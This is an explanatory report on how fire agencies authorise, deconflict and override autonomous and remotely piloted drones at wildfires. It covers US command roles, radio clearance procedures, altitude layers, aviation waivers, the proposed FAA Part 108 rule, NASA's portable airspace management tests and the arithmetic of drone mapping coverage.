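# Autonomous drones in wildfire management: how people redirect, ground and override them

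## Who controls a drone at a wildfire

Fire agencies fly drones, which official documents call uncrewed or unmanned aircraft systems, to map the edge of a wildfire and to find heat that could flare up again. Some drones also drop small incendiary spheres that burn off vegetation ahead of the fire. *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (Hossain, 2026) reports that federal agencies in the United States already do all of this. A person on the ground steers the drone, or supervises software that steers it, through a control link. This radio, cellular or satellite connection carries commands to the drone and sends back its position and status.

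A drone at a wildfire usually shares the airspace with helicopters and airtankers flying low over the same fire. A drone in the wrong place could bring one down, so people other than the one controlling it need ways to move or stop it. They can redirect a flying drone by changing its route, altitude or task. They can ground it by ordering it to land or forbidding it to take off. Grounding can also mean ordering a crew or a whole fleet to stay on the ground. If software is flying the drone, a person can also override the software, replacing its action with a human command.

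### The chain of command

American agencies share one set of drone procedures, the National Wildfire Coordinating Group's *NWCG Standards for Fire Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations* (2024). The group includes federal, state, tribal and local fire agencies, and each decides whether to adopt the group's publications. In April 2025, the group announced a revised edition of the standards in *Updated NWCG Standards for Fire Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations, PMS 515* (2025).

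The chain of command runs from the incident commander, who is in charge of the whole response to a fire, to the remote pilot, who is responsible for the drone's flight whether steering it or supervising its automation. Under the 2024 standards, the pilot needs approval from the commander or someone the commander names before flying any mission on the fire. On a large fire, the commander works from an incident command post with a staff that includes an operations chief, who runs the firefighting, and an air operations director, who organises the aircraft. These people are the drone crew's superiors, and they also order the drone. They agree with the crew beforehand on whether they want a map, live video or a heat image, and how the crew will deliver it.

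To launch a drone, the pilot needs both the commander's approval and clearance from the aerial supervisor, who controls all aircraft over a fire and clears each one in, usually from the air. Several jobs carry this authority, including the air tactical group supervisor and the crew of the lead plane, which guides airtankers to their drops. Jerry Serabia, an aerial supervisor, told Avitt (2026), in *Busy airspace*, that during the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles in January 2025 he was coordinating nine helicopters in the same area where about ten airtankers were taking turns to drop retardant. A drone crew's request for clearance adds to the radio calls the supervisor must handle.

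If no aerial supervisor is on scene, the remote pilot coordinates directly with any aircraft there. The drone always gives way to crewed aircraft. Peter York, head of drone operations at CAL FIRE, California's state fire agency, told Dan Sweet of the magazine *HeliOps* that fire managers regard his drones as "just another participating aircraft", which may or may not get into an area while others are dropping water or retardant there.

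Dispatchers send crews and aircraft to fires and keep track of them. Before a mission, the remote pilot checks with dispatchers that no other flight conflicts with it. Fire drones lack the automatic tracking that dispatchers use to follow crewed aircraft, according to the National Interagency Fire Center's *Wildland Fire Unmanned Aircraft Systems Information and Mission Procedures*, so a dispatcher probably knows where a drone is mainly from its crew's reports. Staff at the command post may have the drone's video on a screen. An operations centre is any place from which people direct drones or the aircraft around them, including dispatch centres, command posts and remote piloting sites.

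None of these people can operate the drone's controls. An aerial supervisor who wants a drone out of the way radios its crew, and the remote pilot sends the command over the control link. With a contractor's drone, a federal drone manager requests clearance and talks to the aerial supervisor while the contractor's pilot flies. An order sent only on the AM frequency that aircraft use to talk to one another will not reach crews on the fireline. The National Interagency Fire Center warns that these crews carry only FM radios and do not monitor that frequency.

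Remote pilots can also refuse unnecessary risk. The Department of the Interior (DOI), which manages national parks and much other federal land, gives everyone in its flying operations the right and the duty to do so, a principle that opens the DOI Office of Aviation Services' *FY 2025 DOI Aviation Safety Summary and Annual Report* (2026). Judging that risk takes some knowledge of fire as well as flying. Under National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG) position standards, drone pilots check in with the supervisor of their stretch of fireline. A 2025 NWCG memo proposed that every drone pilot should have firefighter training and have served satisfactorily as a firefighter.

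### Fireline drones and long-endurance drones

The coordinating group sorts drones into four types, numbered from the largest to the smallest.

| Type | Endurance | Height above ground when collecting data | Maximum range | Usual operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed-wing | 6–14 hours | 3,500–8,000 ft | 50 miles | Contractor |
| 2, fixed-wing | 1–6 hours | 3,500–6,000 ft | 25 miles | Contractor |
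| 3, fixed-wing or rotor | 20–60 minutes | Up to 2,500 ft (fixed-wing) or 2,000 ft (rotor) | 5 miles | Agency |
| 4, fixed-wing or rotor | Up to 30 minutes (fixed-wing) or 20 minutes (rotor) | Up to 1,200 ft | Under 2 miles | Agency |

The group offers these figures only as a guide, because some specialised aircraft fit no class. It gives no figures for Type 1 and 2 rotorcraft. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group repeats these ranges on its page of standard firefighting resources.

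Type 3 and 4 drones are the ones used on the fireline. A firefighter can carry one in by hand or in a small vehicle and launch it wherever there is room. Backpack-sized models make more than 80% of drone flights at the Bureau of Land Management, an Interior agency, according to bureau text in Sensors and Systems' *Uncrewed aircraft reduce cost, lower risk, and improve land management* (2025). A typical task is finding leftover heat, which crews used to do by checking burned ground by hand, sometimes for days. Route Fifty's *How drones and AI are changing the way we fight wildfires* (2025) describes a Forest Service supervisor who reads a thermal map made from drone data and sends firefighters only to the spots that show high heat.

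How far and how high such a drone may fly depends on the agreements and waivers that cover it. The National Interagency Fire Center describes fireline flights as staying within the pilot's sight and no higher than 400 feet, well below the altitudes in the table. But the coordinating group's standards list agreements with the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation authority, that cover flights below 1,200 feet, and waivers for flight beyond visual line of sight, where the remote pilot cannot see the drone. Some Forest Service pilots hold the extra qualification for such flights. The Fire Center's limits therefore seem to describe usual practice on the fireline rather than the most that agency crews can do.

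Contractors generally fly Type 1 and 2 drones out of the pilot's sight, at 3,500 feet or more and typically above every other aircraft on the fire. Their transponders report their position to other aircraft and to controllers. The drones take off and land inside a launch and recovery zone, a cylinder of air that reaches from the ground to the top of the temporary flight restriction. This restriction is the airspace around a fire that the aviation authority closes to most outside aircraft.

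*Mechanized birds* (Avitt, 2022) describes the FVR-90, a drone with a 14-foot wingspan and eight hours' endurance that flew over the Six Rivers Lightning Complex Fire in northern California in 2022. It took off at dusk, as crewed aircraft stopped flying. Its crew talked by radio with hotshots, the specialist firefighting crews on the ground. The drone crew reported heat for the hotshots to check, and the hotshots asked the drone crew to look at ground they were unsure of. One night, a hotshot crew in heavy smoke could not tell whether fire had jumped its line. The drone crew found the spot and radioed its coordinates, and the firefighters put out the fire.

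What it takes to control a drone depends on its size and endurance. The Alta X, the Forest Service's most-flown drone in fiscal 2024, averaged 16 minutes a flight, so it will soon be on the ground even if something goes wrong. An FVR-90 can be miles from its pilot for most of a night, and the pilot can direct it only through the control link.

### How much the drone decides

In the least automated kind of flight, the pilot steers the drone by hand while software keeps it steady. A pilot can instead program a route beforehand, usually parallel lines over an area to be mapped, and let the drone follow it. A more capable drone would be given a goal, such as tracing the fire's edge through a canyon, and choose its own route. An even more capable drone would choose the goal itself, including which canyon to look at.

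Fire agencies fly drones both by hand and along programmed routes. Forest Service pilots practise automated mapping missions in their training flights, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *FY24 FS UAS Report*. CAL FIRE was more conservative, at least shortly after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, when Sweet wrote that its focus "remains manual operations". Automation also handles parts of a flight without determining where the drone goes. Overwatch Aero, a contractor, advertises autonomous vertical take-off and landing for the Type 1 drone it flies for the Interior Department.

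Drones that find their own way to a goal are mostly still in research and demonstration. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are working on software that picks the flight path likely to yield the most information (Spice, 2024). Rain and Sikorsky have demonstrated a larger aircraft, a Black Hawk helicopter that flies itself. Guests entered a mission on a tablet, and the helicopter took off, located a test fire and made three water drops in half an hour. Safety pilots were aboard but did not touch the controls. By July 2026 another California company was demonstrating a system that lets firefighters direct autonomous drones against a fire (TechSpot, *Fire departments are testing autonomous drones that fight wildfires before crews even*, 2026). In November crews in Aspen, Colorado, were training on large AI-assisted drones that carry water or retardant, but *Testing the new generation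 of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (Zander, 2026) left open whether they work. A test fire is also an easy case, and Baydemir (2026), in the review *State-of-the-art electronic systems and decision-making architectures*, lists the limited realism of laboratory and controlled-burn tests among the weaknesses of research in the field.

People still choose the goal. Under the coordinating group's standards, the crew agrees on a mission's purpose with the incident's staff before the flight, and the incident commander or a delegate approves it. Even the Black Hawk searched for a fire on a person's instructions.

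How closely a person supervises a drone is separate from how much the software does. When a person supervises each action, the drone acts only on that person's command or approval. Hand flying works this way, and so would software that proposed every turn and waited for approval. When a person supervises with power to intervene, the drone carries on with its task unless that person steps in, as on a programmed mapping flight or aboard the Black Hawk with its idle safety pilots. With no supervision, nobody is in a position to change what the drone does.

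An agency may encounter that last condition without ever planning for it. Pilots use the term "lost link" for a break in the control link that lasts long enough to start the drone's pre-set response. The drone is then unsupervised until the link returns or the flight ends, however attentive the pilot is. Even with a working link, the pilot's power to intervene depends on the chance to notice a problem and get a command to the aircraft in time.

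### How much agencies fly, and which agencies

The Forest Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, flew nearly 26 times as many drone flights on active incidents in 2025 as in 2019, based on the 2,483% increase Avitt reported in April 2026. He gave no counts, and a percentage that large usually means a small starting number. The agency's hours are easier to judge. Its drones spent 188 hours collecting infrared imagery over wildfires in fiscal 2020 and 1,092 hours in fiscal 2024, nearly six times as many.

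The U.S. Forest Service recorded 17,255 drone flights for all purposes in fiscal 2024, up from 10,205 the year before, with 342 drones and 371 pilots. Much of that flying was not firefighting. Pilot training took 23% of the hours, about as much as infrared work on wildfires. Demand is moving towards small aircraft. Requests for Type 3 rotor drones have grown every year since 2020, and close to 30% of those made for wildfires from 2020 to 2024 were cancelled or went unfilled. Requests for Type 1 aircraft fell over the same years, mainly, the agency says, because there were too few of them. The Interior Department has since bought more Type 1 flying from Overwatch Aero and perhaps other companies. Overwatch Aero announced its contract, which covers the 48 contiguous states, in *Overwatch Aero Awarded Department of the Interior Contract for Emergency Fire UAS* (sUAS News, 2026).

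The Interior Department's own fleet made 7,993 flights in fiscal 2025, about 29% more than the year before, with 567 drones and 583 pilots. One small model, the Skydio X10, made 4,868 of them. The total, which the DOI Office of Aviation Services calls preliminary, covers wildlife surveys, mapping and training as well as fire, but excludes contractor flights. The department's drone flights fell from 10,620 in 2019 to 2,764 in 2020 and have not returned to the 2019 level.

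In California, CAL FIRE doubled its use of drones in 2025, according to *What's Flying Above California's Wildfires* (McNabb, 2025), which draws on the Governor's Office but gives no number of flights. The state can also call on the California Air National Guard's MQ-9 Reapers, military drones that stay up for more than 27 hours and fly above 30,000 feet, far outside the range of the four types.

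The Interior Department gained a new fire agency in 2026, the US Wildland Fire Service (Bellisle and Brown, *As wildfires worsen, Trump administration revives discredited policy to stomp out all*, 2026). Brad Koeckeritz heads its division for uncrewed aircraft (Mountain West News Bureau, *Numerous drone incursions over Spokane fires the latest example of dangerous trend*, Wyoming Public Media, 2026). The Forest Service still runs a separate drone programme. A drone over a federal fire may belong to either agency or to a contractor, but its pilot still needs approval from the incident commander and clearance from the aerial supervisor if one is on scene.

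## Clearing a drone to fly and keeping it apart from crewed aircraft

A drone crew at an American wildfire needs the incident commander's approval, the aerial supervisor's clearance and a legal right to use the airspace. It must also notify dispatchers and the helicopter base and test its radios. These steps come from the 2024 standards of the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG). The 2025 edition may have changed some details, but the main steps are probably the same. Under the standards for drone managers that NWCG (2025) issued in June 2025, managers still carry a card with the radio procedure for approaching a fire, check airspace authorisations and choose launch zones.

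### Steps before take-off

On arrival, the crew agrees with the incident's staff on where and when it will fly, and gets the commander's approval. To drop incendiary spheres, it also needs an approved firing plan.

The pilot must then be authorised to fly under Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules. A small drone that stays in sight can usually fly under Part 107, the FAA's general rules for small drones. Other flights may need an emergency waiver or depend on an agreement between the FAA and the pilot's department. The crew's agency also has its own rules. The Interior Department's current drone policy took effect in January 2025, and the Forest Service updated its standard that July, according to *Mishap References*, a list from the National Interagency Fire Center (NIFC).

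The crew files a public aviation notice to warn other pilots, typically 24 to 72 hours before a planned mission, or as soon as practical on a new fire. It also checks with dispatchers, or whoever controls the temporary flight restriction, for conflicting flights, and calls the helibase, where the fire's helicopters are stationed.

Next the crew tests every means of communication it plans to use, which may include AM and FM radio, a mobile phone and a satellite phone. The crew should not fly unless it can talk to both aircraft and firefighters. Its radios are on the ground, and the National Interagency Fire Center warns that some terrain makes communication difficult. A crew in a canyon may have a good control link to a drone overhead but be unable to reach a helicopter behind the next ridge.

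The 2024 standards are inconsistent about which radios small-drone crews use. In one list of duties, every remote pilot monitors both AM and FM, but in the description of Type 3 and 4 drones, crews communicate only on FM. Drone managers now pack both AM and FM handheld radios, according to NWCG. FM is still the safer way to reach a fireline crew.

Just before launch, the crew records its coordinates, sets the drone's altimeter, works out the mission altitude and runs through the aircraft checklist. It then asks the aerial supervisor for clearance, but should first check how busy the incident is, since its mission may not be a priority.

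If aircraft are present without an aerial supervisor, the drone pilot might offer to stay on the ground until a helicopter has finished its mission, as in the standards' example. If no aircraft are present, the pilot confirms this with dispatch and the incident commander, then makes a "blind" call, addressed to anyone listening, on both the AM and the air-to-ground frequency. A drone pilot already flying alone must answer such calls from incoming aircraft.

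### The Fire Traffic Area

Crewed firefighting aircraft approaching a fire follow a communication procedure called the Fire Traffic Area, which sets two rings around the fire's centre. At or before the outer ring, 12 nautical miles (22 km) out, an arriving pilot calls the aerial supervisor for permission to continue. The supervisor describes the situation over the fire and gives instructions. A pilot who has not made contact must not cross the inner ring, 7 nautical miles (13 km) out. An aircraft flying at 150 knots covers the distance between the rings in two minutes, so a pilot who has not made contact by the outer ring has that long to do so before having to hold.

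The rule for pilots is "communication, clearance, comply". A pilot establishes radio contact, receives and acknowledges a clearance, and then follows it. Radio contact alone does not permit entry, so a pilot who has called the supervisor and heard "stand by" has to wait outside the inner ring.

A drone crew usually launches from inside both rings, so it cannot make these calls on approach. It has to complete the procedure before take-off, because launching first would put an unannounced aircraft over the fire. The drone waits on the ground instead of in the holding area. If it cannot comply with a clearance, perhaps because the assigned altitude is too low for the terrain, it stays on the ground until the supervisor issues an amended clearance and the pilot understands it.

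Every wildfire has a Fire Traffic Area, even when no aircraft are there. If no aerial supervisor is on scene, the first aircraft to arrive sets up the procedure. When the FAA also imposes a temporary flight restriction, the same rules apply inside it, and a drone crew needs clearance from the aircraft in control.

However, the procedure binds only firefighting aircraft. Medical helicopters, police, news aircraft and airport traffic can sometimes legally fly inside a flight restriction without following the procedure. An aerial supervisor can tell a drone crew about known aircraft but cannot promise that no others will appear, so the crew still has to watch and listen for them after it is cleared to fly.

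### A clearance by radio

The coordinating group's sample exchange is set at an imaginary fire called Harper River. The drone's call sign is Unmanned Romeo 41. "Romeo" stands for rotor, 4 is the drone's type, and 1 is its assigned number. From the call sign, the supervisor can tell that this is a small multirotor with a short flight time.

The remote pilot calls the aerial supervisor on the air-to-ground frequency and waits for a reply. The pilot then reports being on the ground in Division A, a named section of the fireline, and asks for the altimeter setting, which the supervisor gives as 30.02 inches of mercury. The pilot repeats the number and requests 6,500 feet and below for a mission in Division A. The supervisor clears the drone to lift off and stay at or below 6,500 feet, and asks for a call when the mission is complete. The supervisor also reports that their own aircraft is at 8,500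 feet and that no others are in the drone's area. The pilot acknowledges.

The altimeter setting comes before the altitude request because an altimeter calculates height from air pressure, which changes with the weather. If two crews use settings a tenth of an inch of mercury apart, their altimeters will differ by about 100 feet at the same height, a large error for aircraft only a few hundred feet apart. Every drone on a fire must therefore be able to fly at an altitude measured from a shared pressure setting. Many small drones display height above the launch point, which is not enough.

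The 6,500 feet in the clearance is also a height above sea level. If the ground at Division A were at 6,000 feet, the drone could fly 500 feet above it, but only 200 feet above a ridge at 6,300 feet. The supervisor, at 8,500 feet, would be 2,500 feet above the ground at Division A. The usual working heights of fire aircraft are measured from the ground, so drone pilots have to convert the cleared altitude to a height above the terrain they will cross.

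One weakness of the sample is that the pilot's last call acknowledges the clearance without repeating the altitude. Pilots normally read altitudes back to air traffic controllers, who can then catch any misheard number. The omission does little harm here because the supervisor approved exactly what the pilot had requested, but it would matter more if the supervisor had assigned a different altitude.

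### Altitude layers

Fire aircraft have usual working heights, which the coordinating group lists in feet above the ground.

| Aircraft or activity | Usual height above ground |
|---|---|
| Helicopter | 0–500 ft, with a hard ceiling |
| Lead plane | 150–1,000 ft |
| Airtanker manoeuvring | 150–1,000 ft |
| Cargo drop by parachute | 150–1,500 ft |
| Airtanker waiting in orbit | 1,000–1,500 ft |
| Aerial supervisor in a helicopter | 500–2,000 ft |
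| Aerial supervisor in an aeroplane | 2,000–2,500 ft |
| Smokejumpers, round parachutes | 1,500 ft |
| Smokejumpers, ram-air parachutes | 3,000 ft |
| Type 4 drone | 1,200 ft and below |
| Type 3 drone | 2,500 ft and below |
| Type 1 and 2 drones | 3,500 ft and above |

Only the large drones have an altitude layer to themselves. At 3,500 feet, they fly 1,000 feet above the aerial supervisor's highest usual position and 500 feet above the smokejumpers' ram-air jump height. Once a large drone reaches its working altitude, the supervisor can mostly leave it there and concentrate on the traffic below.

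Small drones share airspace with nearly all crewed aircraft at a fire. A Type 4 drone's altitude range covers the entire helicopter layer, the lead plane's layer and the lowest part of the airtanker orbit. A Type 3 drone's range extends up to the supervisor's aeroplane. Small drones on the fireline are usually kept below 400 feet, which separates them from orbiting airtankers and the supervisor but puts them entirely inside the helicopter layer. Airtankers and lead planes also enter this airspace when they descend to 150 feet.

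Altitude gives little protection for the drones that agencies use most, so the supervisor has to separate them from other aircraft by place or time. A drone might work in Division A while helicopters drop water in Division C, or wait until the helicopters leave to refuel. The supervisor can also have a crew stop its drone at a checkpoint or "virtual fence" and ask permission to continue. A virtual fence is a line that people agree on, preferably along a known landmark. Unlike with a geofence, the drone's software doesn't stop the aircraft from crossing it.

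The remaining protection is for pilots to see and avoid each other, but the smallest drones are hard to see. In the coordinating group's notes on aerial ignition, ground crews reported trouble keeping track of a drone because it was small and quiet. The pilot of a helicopter carrying a bucket would probably find this even harder. The remote pilot and the drone manager are therefore responsible for keeping the drone apart from crewed aircraft.

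### Launch zones and transponders

A large drone is safest at its working altitude, but it has to pass through the layers used by helicopters, airtankers and supervisors on the way up and again on the way down. Its launch and recovery zone keeps other aircraft away while it climbs and descends.

To choose the zone, the crew discusses possible sites with incident staff and plots them on a map. It then uses terrain data to calculate what would be visible from each site and check that hills will not block the control link. The chosen zone goes onto the incident's aviation maps.

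The zone does not have to stay closed all day. According to the National Interagency Fire Center, the drone manager tells the helibase and either the aerial supervisor or the aircraft on scene when the zone becomes "hot" (active) and when it goes "cold". Fireline crews have no such zone, so their position reports are more important.

Contract Type 1 and 2 drones carry Mode C transponders, which answer radar signals with the aircraft's altitude. Type 3 and 4 drones carry neither these transponders nor ADS-B, which continually broadcasts an aircraft's position. The coordinating group generally requires Mode C on all fire flights, so in practice every flight by these smaller drones depends on one of the rule's broad exceptions. A drone may fly without a transponder if the aerial supervisor on scene permits it. It may also do so if there is no supervisor and the pilot coordinates with other aircraft,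 or if there are no other aircraft and the pilot coordinates with the incident commander and dispatch.

Yoo, Monheim and colleagues explain in *Advancing Wildland Fire Response with NASA's Second Shift Capabilities* that Part 107 prohibits small drones from broadcasting on ADS-B, because the FAA fears that large numbers of them would clutter the data crewed aircraft rely on. Terrain also weakens ADS-B signals at low altitude, where aircraft drop water and retardant. A helicopter pilot with a traffic display may therefore see other helicopters on it but not a drone in the same drainage.

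### Legal routes beyond visual line of sight

The aerial supervisor's clearance coordinates traffic but does not exempt a pilot from aviation law. Most commercial drones must stay where their pilot can see them unless the FAA grants an individual waiver of Part 107. *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the alternative to a waiver as a chain of observers who keep the aircraft continuously in view. This seriously limits drone use in disasters, where the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles.

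In emergencies, fire agencies can get faster approval through a Special Governmental Interest waiver, which can authorise flight beyond visual line of sight inside a temporary flight restriction. The FAA's System Operations Support Center handles requests for these waivers, and drone managers carry the waiver with their incident papers. Such waivers suit fires because the flight restriction has already removed most unrelated air traffic.

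In Section 910 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, Congress directed the FAA to respond faster to requests for emergency airspace access and to develop standard coordination and safety procedures for drones in active fire zones, according to the agency's page *UAS in Wildfire Response* (last updated in January 2026). The FAA says on the same page that it has expedited emergency authorisations, but it gives no waiting times.

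Standing agreements cover more routine work. The Interior Department has one for night flights and flights below 1,200 feet, and a separate certificate for "extended" visual line of sight, a category between flying within ordinary sight and flying fully beyond it. The Forest Service flies under an agreement between the FAA and the Department of Agriculture. Each document has its own conditions, so different agencies flying the same model of drone on the same fire may have different legal limits.

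An outside operator, such as a company or another public body, may hold its own flight restriction for drones flying beyond visual line of sight. NWCG's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* page warns incident commanders that if a wildfire starts inside the restricted area, firefighting aircraft may be unable to enter. It advises them to tell crews about the delay and to choose tactics that do not depend on prompt air support. A 2023 interagency bulletin describes an FAA procedure for reducing these conflicts.

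### The proposed Part 108

The FAA wants to replace most individual waivers with a general rule for flight beyond visual line of sight, called Part 108. The rule is not yet final. The agency published its proposal on 7 August 2025, and the law gave it 16 months from then to finish. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026, four days before the deadline, the final version was still with the White House's regulatory review office, where it had been since 10 July. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that its contents were not public when it went there. Its effects on fire agencies can therefore only be judged from the proposal.

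That proposal would move responsibility away from the individual remote pilot. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions for operators that hold a certificate, which authorises larger or riskier operations. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training and compliance. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary for safety. Neither would need a remote pilot certificate from the FAA.

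A flight coordinator might never steer a drone and could watch several at once. The proposal sets no single limit on the number. Nilsson (2025), an aviation lawyer, explains in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that section 108.210(b) would forbid giving coordinators more drones than they can handle safely, in emergencies as well as normal conditions. The FAA would evaluate, case by case, plans to fly several drones.

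Lower-risk operators would need only a permit. One kind of permit would cover "civic interest" flights, including public safety work, with its own limits on drone weight and on the population density of the area below. A fire department might use it for small drones. It would be of little use for contractors' mapping drones, which fly at 3,500 feet or more, because Part 108 flights would have to stay at or below 400 feet. Operators could also continue to fly under Part 107, although Nilsson expects existing waivers and exemptions to expire after a transition period. She does not discuss the emergency waivers that fire agencies use.

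Fire drones give way to every crewed aircraft. Under the proposal's most contentious change, drones would have to yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but a crewed aircraft that did not broadcast would sometimes have to yield to the drone. Exceptions would apply near airports and heliports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026. Ryan reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

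For firefighting, the risk would be greatest in the first minutes of a new fire, before the FAA has closed the airspace. A helicopter without a working ADS-B transmitter could meet a delivery or survey drone, and under the proposed wording the helicopter's pilot would have to see the drone and give way.

Canada already has a comparable rule. Since November 2025, the Canadian Aviation Regulations have allowed certified pilots working for certified operators to fly drones of up to 150 kilograms beyond visual line of sight without separate permission for each operation, if they stay low, in uncontrolled airspace and away from populated areas. Riskier flights still need a special certificate. In the European Union, Regulation 2019/947 places most flights beyond visual line of sight in a "specific" category, for which operators generally need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. But the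 EU's basic aviation regulation excludes firefighting by public authorities unless a member state chooses to apply it. A European fire service may therefore have to rely on national law, much as American agencies rely on their own agreements with the FAA.

### NASA's portable airspace system

Voice clearance works only if somebody is available to give it. Aerial supervisors need to see the aircraft they direct, so crewed flying over a fire usually stops in darkness or thick smoke. Yoo and colleagues say crewed aircraft can usually fly for six to eight hours a day. They cite Interior Department research from 2015 to 2017 that found nearly 19% of wildland fires were discovered outside aerial firefighting hours, about two-thirds of them between the end of flying and midnight.

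Drones could work through those hours, but their crews would have to coordinate by radio without anyone overhead. NASA started its ACERO project (Advanced Capabilities for Emergency Response Operations) in 2023 to address this problem. Its main product so far is a prototype, the Portable Airspace Management System. Each unit is a rugged case about the size of carry-on luggage, with a touchscreen computer, a radio that links it to other units and a receiver for ADS-B broadcasts from nearby crewed aircraft.

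The screen shows a map of the fire's edge, the boundary of the flight restriction, crewed aircraft that the receiver can detect, and every drone on the network, with its altitude and speed. It also shows the block of airspace each crew has reserved. Because small drones lack ADS-B, a cable from the drone's ground control station supplies its position.

To reserve a block, a crew marks an area on the map and enters minimum and maximum altitudes, a start time and a duration. The software checks that the block doesn't overlap another crew's at the same time and that it lies entirely inside the flight restriction. If either check fails, it sends the crew a message to replan. During the main field test, a human approver then checked that the block covered the planned flight and gave approval by radio. If a drone left its block or stayed too long, its icon turned orange and an alarm sounded. The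 system did not steer the drone back, so its crew had to act on the alarm.

The units share this information by radio, without mobile coverage or the internet. Hills block radio signals between crews on the ground, so a larger drone carries a relay high enough for all of them to reach. NASA built up to this arrangement in stages:

- At its Ames centre in California, three units out of sight of one another successfully exchanged flight plans.
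- At its Langley centre in Virginia, a relay on a large drone connected two smaller drones and several ground radios.
- Near Watsonville, California, in November 2024, an Overwatch Aero drone linked three units while two small drones flew. Pilots deliberately submitted conflicting plans and left their approved areas, and the units alerted them, NASA reported.

The larger test took place in the mountains near Salinas, California, from 17 to 26 March 2025. *Integration and Testing of a UAS Airspace Management System* (Bakowski, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes 11 runs that averaged an hour and 14 minutes. Each run used two Alta X drones and one large drone with a relay. The fire and its flight restriction were simulated. According to NASA (2025), Joby Aviation also flew a remotely piloted aircraft about as large as a Cessna Grand Caravan over the site, and Joby's mission software exchanged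 position and flight plans with NASA's system.

Participants created 40 blocks of airspace, and crews flew in 37 of them. Participants also tested the software by submitting 19 overlapping plans and 20 that crossed the boundary of the flight restriction, and it detected all of them. Most of these errors were deliberate and entered with guidance from NASA staff, so they show that the checks work but not how often a tired crew would make such mistakes. The alarms for drones outside their blocks were tested more realistically because, although researchers arranged some of the departures, others were unintended.

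The test also showed how much the system depends on its relay drone. In one exercise, crews submitted plans before the relay drone had taken off, so each unit had only its own crew's plan and could not check it against the others. The approver could not see the blocks either, so crews had to describe them over the radio. On a real fire, the relay drone itself would have to launch under these conditions, and everyone would return to voice coordination if it had to land.

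All eight people who rated the display's usability chose "high" or "very high", and the average ratings for awareness of drones, crewed traffic, airspace blocks, the fireline and the flight restriction all fell between "agree" and "strongly agree". Several users worried that one item on the map could hide another, such as an aircraft icon beneath a block of airspace. They also asked for more noticeable alerts and a side view to make altitudes easier to compare.

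This evidence is encouraging but thin. Most participants were experienced fire drone operators, which makes their opinions useful, but there were few of them, and NASA staff had set up the equipment beforehand. The tests involved three drones and an occasional visiting aircraft, far less traffic than an aerial supervisor had to handle over the Palisades Fire. NASA describes the system as a future "air boss" for remotely piloted aircraft, but so far it has tested that role only with a human mission commander who remained responsible for keeping the aircraft apart throughout.

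Mixed traffic would be harder because the display can show a crewed aircraft only if one of the units picks up its broadcast, and a ridge may block the signal from a low-flying helicopter. Sharing data between units in different places makes a missed aircraft less likely, but a crew still has to make its radio calls when the map shows no traffic.

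## Mapping a fire by drone under human direction

After the aerial supervisor clears a mapping flight, the drone crew must produce a map the incident commander can use. On many missions, a data specialist joins the remote pilot to plan the images, process them and deliver the result. NWCG (2025) issued standards for this job in July 2025.

### Choosing the product

The specialist first finds out which decision the flight will inform. That determines which product to make, which sensor and software to use, who will receive it and by when. The specialist also plans a second way to deliver the product, such as a memory stick, in case the internet connection fails.

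While a fire is still spreading, staff usually need to see the whole perimeter and the areas of most intense heat. Once it is mostly smouldering, they need to find the remaining heat near homes or other places at risk. At that stage, the USDA Forest Service's *Fire Imaging Technologies for Wildland Fire Operations* (2020) advises staff to name an area, such as one flank, rather than have the aircraft cover the whole fire. In a late 2017 poll that the guide describes, most incident staff preferred finished map files to photographs or video. Live video has helped crews find spot fires and monitor burnouts, but watching it is laborious and may require extra people and equipment.

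Some missions hardly need a map, because a prompt location is more useful than a detailed map the next morning. DroneXL (2026) describes a drone crew at Alaska's Sawmill Creek fire that flew the perimeter with a thermal camera and directed firefighters to the heat one spot at a time. Firefighters held the fire to 14.8 acres.

### Planning the route

A person programs a mapping flight by marking the target area and choosing the camera, altitude and spacing. Planning software then draws the parallel lines for the drone to follow.

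Neighbouring photographs must show some of the same ground because the software that joins them matches features that appear in both. Overlap is the share of ground that a photograph has in common with the next one on the same flight line, and sidelap is the share in common between neighbouring lines. Thurau (2021), in *Infrared Image Processing and CWN Incident Support*, an Interior Department training presentation, recommends 85% overlap and 66% sidelap for thermal images. Thermal images need this much because they contain fewer distinctive points than visible-light images. The camera he describes records thermal images of 640 by 512 pixels, with a single value per pixel, and visible-light images of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels in three colours.

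How fast a drone can map depends on its swath, the width of ground that the camera sees. If h is the drone's height above flat ground and FOV is the camera's side-to-side field of view, then:

swath = 2h × tan(FOV/2)

coverage per hour = swath × (1 − sidelap) × speed × 3,600 seconds

The table shows this calculation for two hypothetical drones. Their heights match the usual 3,500-foot (1,070 m) floor for large drones and 400-foot (about 120 m) ceiling for fireline drones, and the other inputs are illustrative.

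| | Large drone | Small drone |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 1,070 m | 120 m |
| Field of view | 40° | 40° |
| Sidelap | 30% | 70% |
| Speed | 25 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Swath | 779 m | 87 m |
| Distance between lines | 545 m | 26 m |
| Coverage per hour | 49 km² | 0.9 km² |

The large drone covers 52 times as much ground as the small one because it flies higher (a factor of 8.9), flies faster (2.5) and uses wider line spacing (2.3). The small drone captures more detail. With a thermal camera 640 pixels wide, one pixel would span 14 centimetres of ground from the small drone and 1.2 metres from the large one.

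Real coverage is lower, since the formula leaves out turns, climbs and battery changes. The large drone's 30% sidelap is also less than half what Thurau recommends for thermal images. At 66% sidelap, the drone would cover only 24 square kilometres an hour. The small drone could map about 0.3 square kilometres in a 20-minute flight.

Crewed aircraft map fires much faster than drones. The Forest Service's National Infrared Operations programme flies line scanners that cover roughly 400 to 1,600 square kilometres an hour, usually at night. But those aircraft may have many fires to map, while a drone crew can stay with one fire and return to a flank when asked.

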